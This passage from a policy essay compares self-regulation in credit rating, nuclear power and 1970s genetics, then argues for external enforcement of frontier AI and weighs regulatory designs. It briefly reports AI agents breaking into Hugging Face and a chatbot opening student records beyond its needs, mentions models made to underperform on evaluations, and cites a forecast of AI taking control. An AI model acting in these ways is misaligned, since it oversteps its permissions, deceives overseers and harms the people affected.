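Investors who bought bundles of mortgages relied on credit raters, mainly Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, to judge their safety. The banks that sold the bundles paid for the ratings. The top rating, AAA, had historically meant an expected loss of less than 0.05 percent. In a second statement to the Senate inquiry, Levin reported that 93 percent of the AAA securities issued in 2006 and backed by high-risk "subprime" mortgages had since fallen to junk status, as had 91 percent of those from 2007.

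Some of this was honest error, because the raters had little data on the new kinds of risky mortgage. But they also put off correcting their mistakes. In July 2006 Standard & Poor's adopted a stricter model for new mortgage securities but decided not to retest those it had already rated. One of its analysts complained about having to "massage" the numbers "to preserve market share". The chief executive of Moody's later told his staff that their competitors "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and rated everything as investment grade.

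A bank that disliked one firm's rating could take its business to another, so a strict rater lost revenue. Little outside pressure pushed raters to be strict. The law barred the main securities regulator from evaluating the raters' models and did not let investors sue them even over reckless ratings.

### Asilomar: restraint before the money arrived

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create something that caused cancer. In 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to suspend certain experiments until they understood the dangers, as Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* recounts. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 a group of mostly scientists met at Asilomar in California, drew up safety guidelines and ended the moratorium for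 most of the work.

The scientists gave up little by pausing, since the pause lasted about seven months and almost no companies were using the technology yet. In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, one participant, Alexander Capron, recalls that the others were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Laboratory workers would have been the first to suffer from an accident, so the scientists were protecting themselves and their students as well as the public. Violations were hard to hide for long in a small field where careers depended on publishing. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

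Commercial incentives soon put those rules under pressure. By 1977 several teams were racing to copy the gene for insulin, a drug with an obvious market. Within a year of the rules taking effect, one team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them by using carrier DNA that the government had not yet certified as safe. The researchers destroyed the result and repeated the work with approved material.

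Most of the dangers that worried Berg's committee turned out to be small, so nobody can show that the pause prevented any harm. Historians disagree about what the pause was for. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Luis Campos describes three competing accounts of it: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, and an elite's attempt to avoid outside regulation. The second and third can both be partly true. A 2025 essay posted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that the Asilomar approach may have protected scientists' independence in the short run but later bred distrust.

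### When self-regulation has held

The cases differ in ways that help explain the results:

| Case | Who bore the harm or risk | Who could see violations | How many organisations | Outside penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Workers and neighbours | Anyone could see reported emissions, but not whether a company followed the code | 130 to 160 members | None behind the code | Members improved no faster than non-members |
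| INPO | The public, and every operator | Inspectors from other plants | A few dozen operators | Fines, closure, loss of insurance | Large improvement, with serious lapses |
| Washington Mutual | Investors and the financial system | Government examiners | One bank and two main regulators | Available, but unused until 2008 | Collapse |
| Credit raters | Investors and the public | Almost nobody, until borrowers defaulted | Three large firms | Very weak | Inflated ratings |
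| Asilomar | Laboratory workers, then the public | Other scientists | A small field | Loss of grants from 1976 | Restraint mostly held |

The three raters did much worse than the nuclear operators, so having few firms is not enough. Who pays the inspector isn't decisive either, since INPO's members pay for INPO just as banks paid the raters. But a nuclear operator that disliked its grade could not hire a more lenient inspector, while banks could choose among raters. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that financial firms could even pick their preferred regulators.

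Self-regulation seems to hold when most of these conditions are in place:

- Each member loses something substantial when another member fails.
- People who understand the work can see what members actually do.
- Members cannot shop around for an easier inspector.
- Somebody outside the industry can impose a serious penalty and is willing to use it.
- A careful member does not lose much business to a careless one.

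King's own list for the Tuck School also includes outside pressure and impartial checks. He adds that successful schemes give members a forum for revising the rules, which matters for a technology that changes quickly.

### How frontier AI compares

A catastrophe could ruin every AI developer at once, but smaller accidents mostly hurt the company that causes them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI, and Anthropic still sold shares to the public four months later. No law makes AI developers help pay for one another's accidents, as nuclear reactor owners must. Such a law would give developers a financial reason to want their rivals inspected.

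**Visibility.** King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law made factories report their emissions. AI developers publish nothing comparable. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot that had begun opening students' personal records without needing them. Engineers fixed the fault and nobody recorded it. August finds that most organisations keep no record of such near misses, and says teams inside OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of the Hugging Face break-in.

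Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. This is uncomfortably close to the position of credit rating agencies, whose fees come from the issuers they rate. The advice to rotate bank examiners and base them outside the banks they examine also applies to evaluators embedded in AI companies.

The US government has forced a developer to withdraw models, so AI developers face a threat of outside penalties, as nuclear operators did from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But nuclear operators could read the Commission's rules, and an AI developer can't avoid a penalty by behaving well if the government won't publish its standard. The European Union's rules are clearer.

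AI differs most from nuclear power in what a company can lose by being careful. American utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, and state regulators let them recover reasonable costs from their customers. A utility that closed a plant for repairs did not lose customers to a rival, but an AI developer that delays a model might.

AI researchers had a chance to act before so much money was at stake. In January 2017 they held their own meeting at Asilomar and agreed on principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk both signed. The National Institutes of Health had made following its DNA rules a condition of funding, but no major funder did the same with the AI principles, and both men later led competing AI companies.

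On these five conditions, frontier AI in late 2026 looks more like credit rating than nuclear power. In three other respects, none of the older industries closely resembles it.

AI changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO inspects a plant about every two years, which suits machines that run for decades, but an AI company may release several models in that time. INPO's inspectors also know what a well-run reactor looks like, while inspectors of a superintelligence would have no example of one that had been run safely.

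Unlike nuclear utilities, AI developers also have rivals abroad. A Pennsylvania utility loses nothing if a Chinese reactor runs more cheaply, so national rules were enough to protect careful operators from careless ones. Nuclear operators extended peer inspection across borders after the Chernobyl disaster, and Soviet operators joined a new worldwide association in 1989. This cooperation is encouraging, but those operators were not competing for customers or military advantage.

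Finally, the older industries could learn from their disasters. Three Mile Island, Bhopal and the crash of 2008 all left governments able to respond, but losing control of a superintelligence might not. Asilomar is the only case here in which people acted before an accident, and the danger was probably much smaller than they feared. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is also smaller than feared will see less reason to accept strict rules in advance.

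### The risk of choosing convenient cases

A writer could easily pick cases from these industries to support almost any view of AI governance. People who trust companies could cite INPO, those who trust states could cite Canadian banks, and those who trust neither could cite Washington Mutual and its raters. Citing Davis-Besse could make nuclear self-regulation look like a failure, and citing Responsible Care's later audits could make chemical self-regulation look like a partial success.

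Even the OCC chose its foreign reviewers from countries with some of the world's safest banks. That was a sensible way to get good advice, but it could not show whether supervisors elsewhere had used the same methods and failed.

The five cases also can't establish which of the five conditions are essential, or whether a strong penalty could make up for fierce competition. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them.

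Comparing industries with and without codes would also be misleading. Nash, who has studied trade associations, found that environmental codes arise in industries that the public already sees as unsafe or untrustworthy. These industries would probably have worse records even if their codes helped. King and Lenox reduced this problem by comparing companies within one industry, so their result deserves more weight than a success story from an industry where every company joined.

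A fairer test would start with every industry that adopted a safety code after a disaster, including the obscure ones. Researchers would score each industry on the five conditions before looking at its accident record, so they could not adjust the scores to fit the outcome.

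## The case for external governance and the objections to it

Most industries that policed themselves well had somebody outside who could punish them. An argument from incentives reaches the same conclusion about AI without relying on those comparisons:

1. Restraint costs a developer time or money.
2. A developer that bears this cost alone either loses ground to its rivals or gives up the restraint.
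3. Restraint therefore has to bind every serious rival.
4. Each rival could still gain by breaking the rule, so somebody who does not profit from speed has to enforce it.

AI companies' own statements support the first step. OpenAI says it paused training in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Both companies gain from making their sacrifices sound large, and a delay can also have benefits. Anthropic's helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

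Whether the second step holds depends on how long the restraint lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for weeks and stayed among the leaders, but neither has tried a six-month pause. According to Downes's commentary on Amodei, Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing.

The companies broadly accept the third step. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". OpenAI has written that technical work inside individual labs will not be enough, and that shared standards should cover when development slows or stops.

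The fourth step is more controversial because it takes the decision away from the companies. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues for doing so on the grounds that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, however sincere he is.

### Whether it matters who leads the companies

Suppose a good leader is one who would give up a large profit to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a bad leader is one who would not. The argument works differently for each:

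| Step | Leaders are good | Leaders are bad | Nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is costly | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Restraint alone does not last | Holds if the cost is high | They never try it | Holds or does not arise |
| A rule must bind every rival | Holds, so that each can rely on the others | Holds, because none will volunteer | Holds |
| An outsider must enforce it | Inspection may be enough | Penalties are necessary | Penalties are the safer choice |

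Good leaders face something like a stag hunt, in which each would hold back from racing if sufficiently confident that the other would too. With the payoffs used earlier, a developer needs to be at least 50 percent sure that its rival won't race. If racing carries an expected penalty of f, the required confidence falls to (1 − f)/2, so a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 25 percent. A good leader could therefore welcome the penalty even if they never expect to incur it.

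The last column describes the real situation, because people who have studied Amodei and Altman for years disagree about their motives, and the next head of either company may be quite different. If the public sets up outside enforcement, it will cause some unnecessary inspections and delays if the leaders turn out to be good, but having no enforcement could lead to a catastrophe if they turn out to be bad.

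This comparison favours enforcement unless delay is very harmful. Amodei wrote in September that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. A rule that slowed medical research along with everything else could lead to many deaths, so it matters a great deal which activities the rule covers.

### How large a penalty has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an expected penalty of f for racing would change developer A's payoffs to:

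| | A restrains | A races |
|---|---|---|
| B restrains | 3 | 4 − f |
| B races | 0 | 1 − f |

If B restrains, A does better by restraining when 3 > 4 − f. If B races, A does better by restraining when 0 > 1 − f. Both conditions simplify to f > 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, racing gives A 2.5 instead of 3 if B restrains, and −0.5 instead of 0 if B races. A then restrains whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same.

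The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors catch a racing developer with probability q, the fine has to be more than 1/q:

| Chance of catching a developer that races | Fine must be more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 5% | 20 |

Inspectors also sometimes fine restrained developers by mistake. If they do so with probability w, holding back becomes less attractive, and the fine must exceed 1/(q − w) to deter racing. Suppose inspectors catch 20 percent of developers that race but also fine 10 percent of those that don't. The fine must then exceed 10 instead of 5, and a restrained developer would lose more than 1 on average. No fine can deter racing if inspectors are as likely to fine a restrained developer as one that races.

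Real fines may be far too small. If one unit in the table is worth $10 billion and inspectors catch one violation in five, the fine has to exceed $50 billion to deter violations. The European Union's maximum fine, 3 percent of worldwide turnover, would be $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion. According to BestHub, Anthropic's June proposals would tie penalties to global revenue and raise them for repeat offences. Even then, a company could not pay a fine larger than the value of its assets.

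Harsh penalties can partly make up for weak detection. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that if the government is willing to impose such penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies use their computing power. The group would still prefer auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

A regulator could also order a racing developer to stop, but the order alone may not be enough to deter racing. Suppose that a developer caught racing ends up where restraint would have left it. Against a restrained rival, the average payoff from racing is then 4 − q, which is more than the 3 from restraint unless detection is certain. A halt order therefore needs to come with a fine or last long enough to set the developer back further than it had got ahead.

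Fines alone are not enough either. A fine imposed after a catastrophe comes too late, and a company that had built superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. External governance needs both halt orders, to prevent the worst outcomes, and penalties, to deter companies from breaking the rules in the hope of not being caught.

### Regulators have incentives too

If power and incentives corrupt the judgement of company leaders, they should do the same to regulators. The case for external governance would then refute itself, because regulation would only replace one group of self-interested people with another. Officials do have reasons to favour rapid AI development, including economic growth and rivalry with China.

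James Madison answered a similar objection in 1788, when he defended the proposed US Constitution in No. 51 of *The Federalist*. He accepted that officials would be ambitious and argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He proposed to divide power among branches of government so that the officials in each had the means and a personal motive to resist the others.

Power over AI could be divided among an agency that tests models, courts that review its decisions, states that can pass stricter laws and outside evaluators who publish what they find. Some of them would gain by exposing a careless company. Parekh points out that trial lawyers and state attorneys general remain involved if obeying a federal law does not protect developers from lawsuits. A lawyer who wins damages has no reason to care whether the developer falls behind.

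Dividing power among several bodies helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose three bodies each have a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 3 percent. If they all overlook it because they fear losing to China, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. A federal agency, a federal auditor and a presidential task force could easily share that fear, so including courts and states is useful.

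Extra checks also cause more false alarms. If any of the three bodies can stop a model, and each independently stops 10 percent of safe ones by mistake, together they will block about 27 percent of safe models. That may be acceptable for the few most powerful systems, but it would be a bad way to regulate ordinary software.

Lawmakers can also leave officials less discretion to abuse. The AI Futures Project notes that a limit on computing power would apply equally to every frontier developer, so a government could not use it to punish a company it disliked. Judging each company's risk separately is more precise but makes favouritism easier. The group suggests averaging several assessors' estimates, using the same weights for every company, but still expects companies to pressure the assessors.

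The objection refutes the claim that officials are trustworthy, but external governance requires only that their interests differ enough from the companies' for each to catch some of the other's failures. Those interests differ less when a president promises never to stifle the industry's growth.

### Rules that favour large companies

When Amodei proposed new rules in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and David Sacks has since done so. His argument depends on fixed costs. If testing and legal work cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 million in revenue spends 10 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $100 billion spends 0.005 percent.

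Sacks also objects to the threshold at which the rules would apply. Anthropic's draft bill would have treated a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That is about a hundredth of the computation needed to train today's leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks wrote in an October post, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), that some of the ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

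This is a good objection to a fixed threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold that only the largest companies can reach today will include much smaller ones in a few years. But legislators can fix this without giving up on regulation. BestHub reports that Anthropic's June proposal applied only to developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Legislators could also define the threshold as a share of the largest recent training run, so that it rises as training runs grow.

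Sacks's broader charge of regulatory capture shows who might benefit from a rule, but not whether the rule is necessary. The race model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn suggests that companies may sincerely want common constraints, because each would like to slow down if the others did too. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian legislators that company heads are "desperate" for something to defuse the race, but that they also want to make a great deal of money. A company with both motives would ask for real rules and try to write them in its own favour, so legislators should take the request seriously but have someone else draft the rules.

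The fear of capture is also a poor reason to prefer self-governance. If large companies can bend a public regulator to their interests, they can more easily bend rules that they write, check and change themselves. Sacks's alternative is close to self-governance. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he calls fears about AI's harms "a panic". Anyone who shares that view has good reason to reject costly rules, but if the danger is real, people would be no safer without a regulator, even though they should worry about capture.

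### Knowledge and speed

Governments may be too slow and know too little to regulate AI well. In a 2018 talk, Jade Leung argued that AI companies should lead instead, at least while governance was still taking shape. She said laws treat a technology as fixed, while AI changes quickly and often unpredictably. Officials who lack expertise tend to impose strict rules early out of fear, or act too late and do too little. Companies see new developments first and already operate across borders.

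Leung assumed that companies care about profit, but thought profit could push them towards good rules. Badly designed regulation is expensive, so a company gains by behaving well before governments feel they must step in. Customers and employees punish companies that offend public values, and every company needs a functioning world to sell to. As a precedent, Leung described how firms that make DNA to order began screening their customers voluntarily, a practice that became US policy a couple of years later.

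The first reason applies only while companies expect governments to act, so it supports a credible threat of regulation more than it supports leaving governance to companies. DNA screening is also an easier case than AI, because screening an order costs much less than holding back a finished model. Leung said that companies can't pass laws, that monitoring often needs a third party, and that some companies don't care about safety and get away with it. Her talk is best read as a case for letting companies design the first safeguards, and companies have since done much of this.

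Governments' slowness relative to AI is a bigger problem now than in 2018. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares legislatures to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He adds that governments are often slow for good reason, since they should not use their grave powers hastily.

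One answer is to choose rules that require little expertise. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make companies slow down today with almost no preparation. One of its options would require developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making AI more capable.

Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so developers would have to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code. A company that secretly used the share reserved for safety to improve its models would then pay for all of that research and have to publish it for its rivals to use. Developers might still try to cheat, for instance by making a model do badly on purpose when regulators measure its capabilities.

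Legislatures can also pass a law and let an agency adjust it. Under Amodei's plan, for example, an agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially without a new vote. This partly addresses the lack of speed that Leung found, but it also gives unelected officials more power.

### Rivals abroad

A rule has to bind every serious rival, but an American law can't stop a Chinese developer. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project adds that American restraint would itself slow China by leaving Chinese companies less to copy, since they train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms.

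These replies justify a modest slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

An example from the AI Futures Project shows how much danger could remain under a national rule. Its forecasters chose the numbers for illustration and are highly uncertain about them. In the example, AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control from people, and American regulation could lower this to about 40 percent without letting China get ahead. The rule would allow each of three companies a risk of roughly 1 percent a month, for a combined risk of about 42 percent over 18 months. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

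They suggest tightening the American limit if China regulates too and relaxing it if China speeds up. This would reward Chinese restraint, but whichever country cared least about safety would set the pace for both. The clauses that let AI companies match a careless rival have the same weakness.

Countries can prepare for an agreement before they are ready to sign one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would take little effort, and it would matter a great deal if both governments later wanted to stop but otherwise could not prove that they had.

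### Too much power in one place

A government strong enough to stop every AI developer might use that strength for other purposes. OpenAI opposes concentrating power in a few companies, governments or individuals. Leaving companies unregulated could also concentrate power, since the winner of an unregulated race could be an unelected company more powerful than any agency.

How much danger external governance adds depends on what officials may do. An agency that can only refuse permission never operates a superintelligence itself. A national AI project would give officials direct command of the most capable systems, so it would need much stronger checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes some:

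- Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.
- A team separate from the project's managers would monitor risk.
- A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models.

Such a board would be a real check only if the president could not dismiss its members for decisions the president disliked. Even then, the project's staff might force the board to back down in a crisis, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

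Officials could abuse even a simple veto, for example by approving their friends' models and blocking their critics'. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that governments can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still supports the veto power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

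The US government already has much of this power and used it against Anthropic in June without a published standard. A law that required written reasons, public criteria and a quick appeal to a court could leave officials with less arbitrary power than they have now.

### Comparing the main designs

Supporters of external governance disagree about what it should look like. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. He writes that saying one wants it is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways of doing it. He expects governments to attempt it soon anyway, and to adopt a bad version if nobody has worked out a good one.

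Amodei's proposed legislation has five elements. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check the company's practices. A waiting period would slow AI that improves AI. An agency could hold back models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

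Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train. It would change the incentives of every American developer, because a company that rushed ahead could lose the right to train or use its new model. The plan is less specific about funding. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with Amodei's June essay of the same name, says governments and industry should ensure that evaluators are funded, which leaves open whether companies would pay the people evaluating them.

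Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on the computing power used for research, because thresholds reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the cap for now. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposals explain the trade-off. If regulators judged risk directly, companies might adopt a method that was safer but ten times less efficient. A fixed cap gives them no reason to do so. But regulators would have to judge the risk competently, while enforcing a cap only requires an honest count of the computing power used.

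**Shared capability limits.** Altman and Brockman want developers to adopt shared perplexity limits, the first of which would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for breaking the rules. The proposal could help developers that already prefer mutual restraint, since a shared number is easier to compare than a promise to be careful, but it would not deter a developer that gains by racing.

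OpenAI and Anthropic had already differed on enforcement in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic proposed testing modelled on aviation, with the government able to block or reverse a release.

**Licensed private verifiers.** Under this design, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations that compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". Dean Ball, who now works for OpenAI, has argued for a version called "private governance", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters think private verifiers would understand AI better than officials do and update their standards faster.

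The idea has begun to enter law. This spring Connecticut passed a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. A California bill that would have protected certified developers from lawsuits failed this year. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

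AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A strict verifier would lose customers, as a strict credit rater did before 2008, so verifiers would have an incentive to be lenient. The government could remove this incentive by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a levy on the industry. A levy of 0.1 percent of computing spending would raise $50 million a year from a developer that spends $50 billion, enough to pay 125 evaluators $400,000 each. Those salaries would also address Karpf's worry that poorly paid evaluators will want jobs at the companies they examine.

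**Liability and insurance.** The same essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. The developer would still pay, but an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money. A careless developer would face higher premiums, and an insurer could in effect stop a release by refusing to cover it.

Liability insurance works best for accidents that insurers can afford to cover. Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the insurer can expect to pay only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt before covering the full loss. The premium would then reflect only about a hundredth of the expected damage. An insurer could also collect premiums for years before a rare disaster showed they were too low. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but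 think it can't ensure safety alone.

**An international prohibition.** Countries could agree to ban superintelligence, or the research that leads to it, until scientists know how to make it safe. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Krueger suggests enforcing limits through computer chips, since nobody can continue at the present pace without huge numbers of them and the energy to run them. Of these designs, only a ban is meant to change the incentives of foreign rivals as well as domestic ones, but it requires the most agreement and the most intrusive inspections.

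| Design | Who pays the assessor | Who can stop training or a release | What happens to a developer that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's legislation | Not settled | The government, for both | It may lose the use of its model |
| Shared capability limits | Not stated | Nobody named | It breaks a promise |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | Depends on the law | It may lose its certificate and the legal benefits |
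| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | An insurer, by refusing cover | It pays more or loses its cover |
| International prohibition | Governments | Governments, for both | It faces penalties in every country that has joined |

Governments could combine these designs. Insurance could cover ordinary accidents, and an agency with the power to halt training could handle dangers too large to insure. Verifiers assigned by the agency could do much of the testing, and officials could use a shared measure of capability to decide which models to examine. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simplest rules and adding more demanding ones as regulators learn to apply them. A government could impose a waiting period while it hires the experts it needs to judge a safety case.
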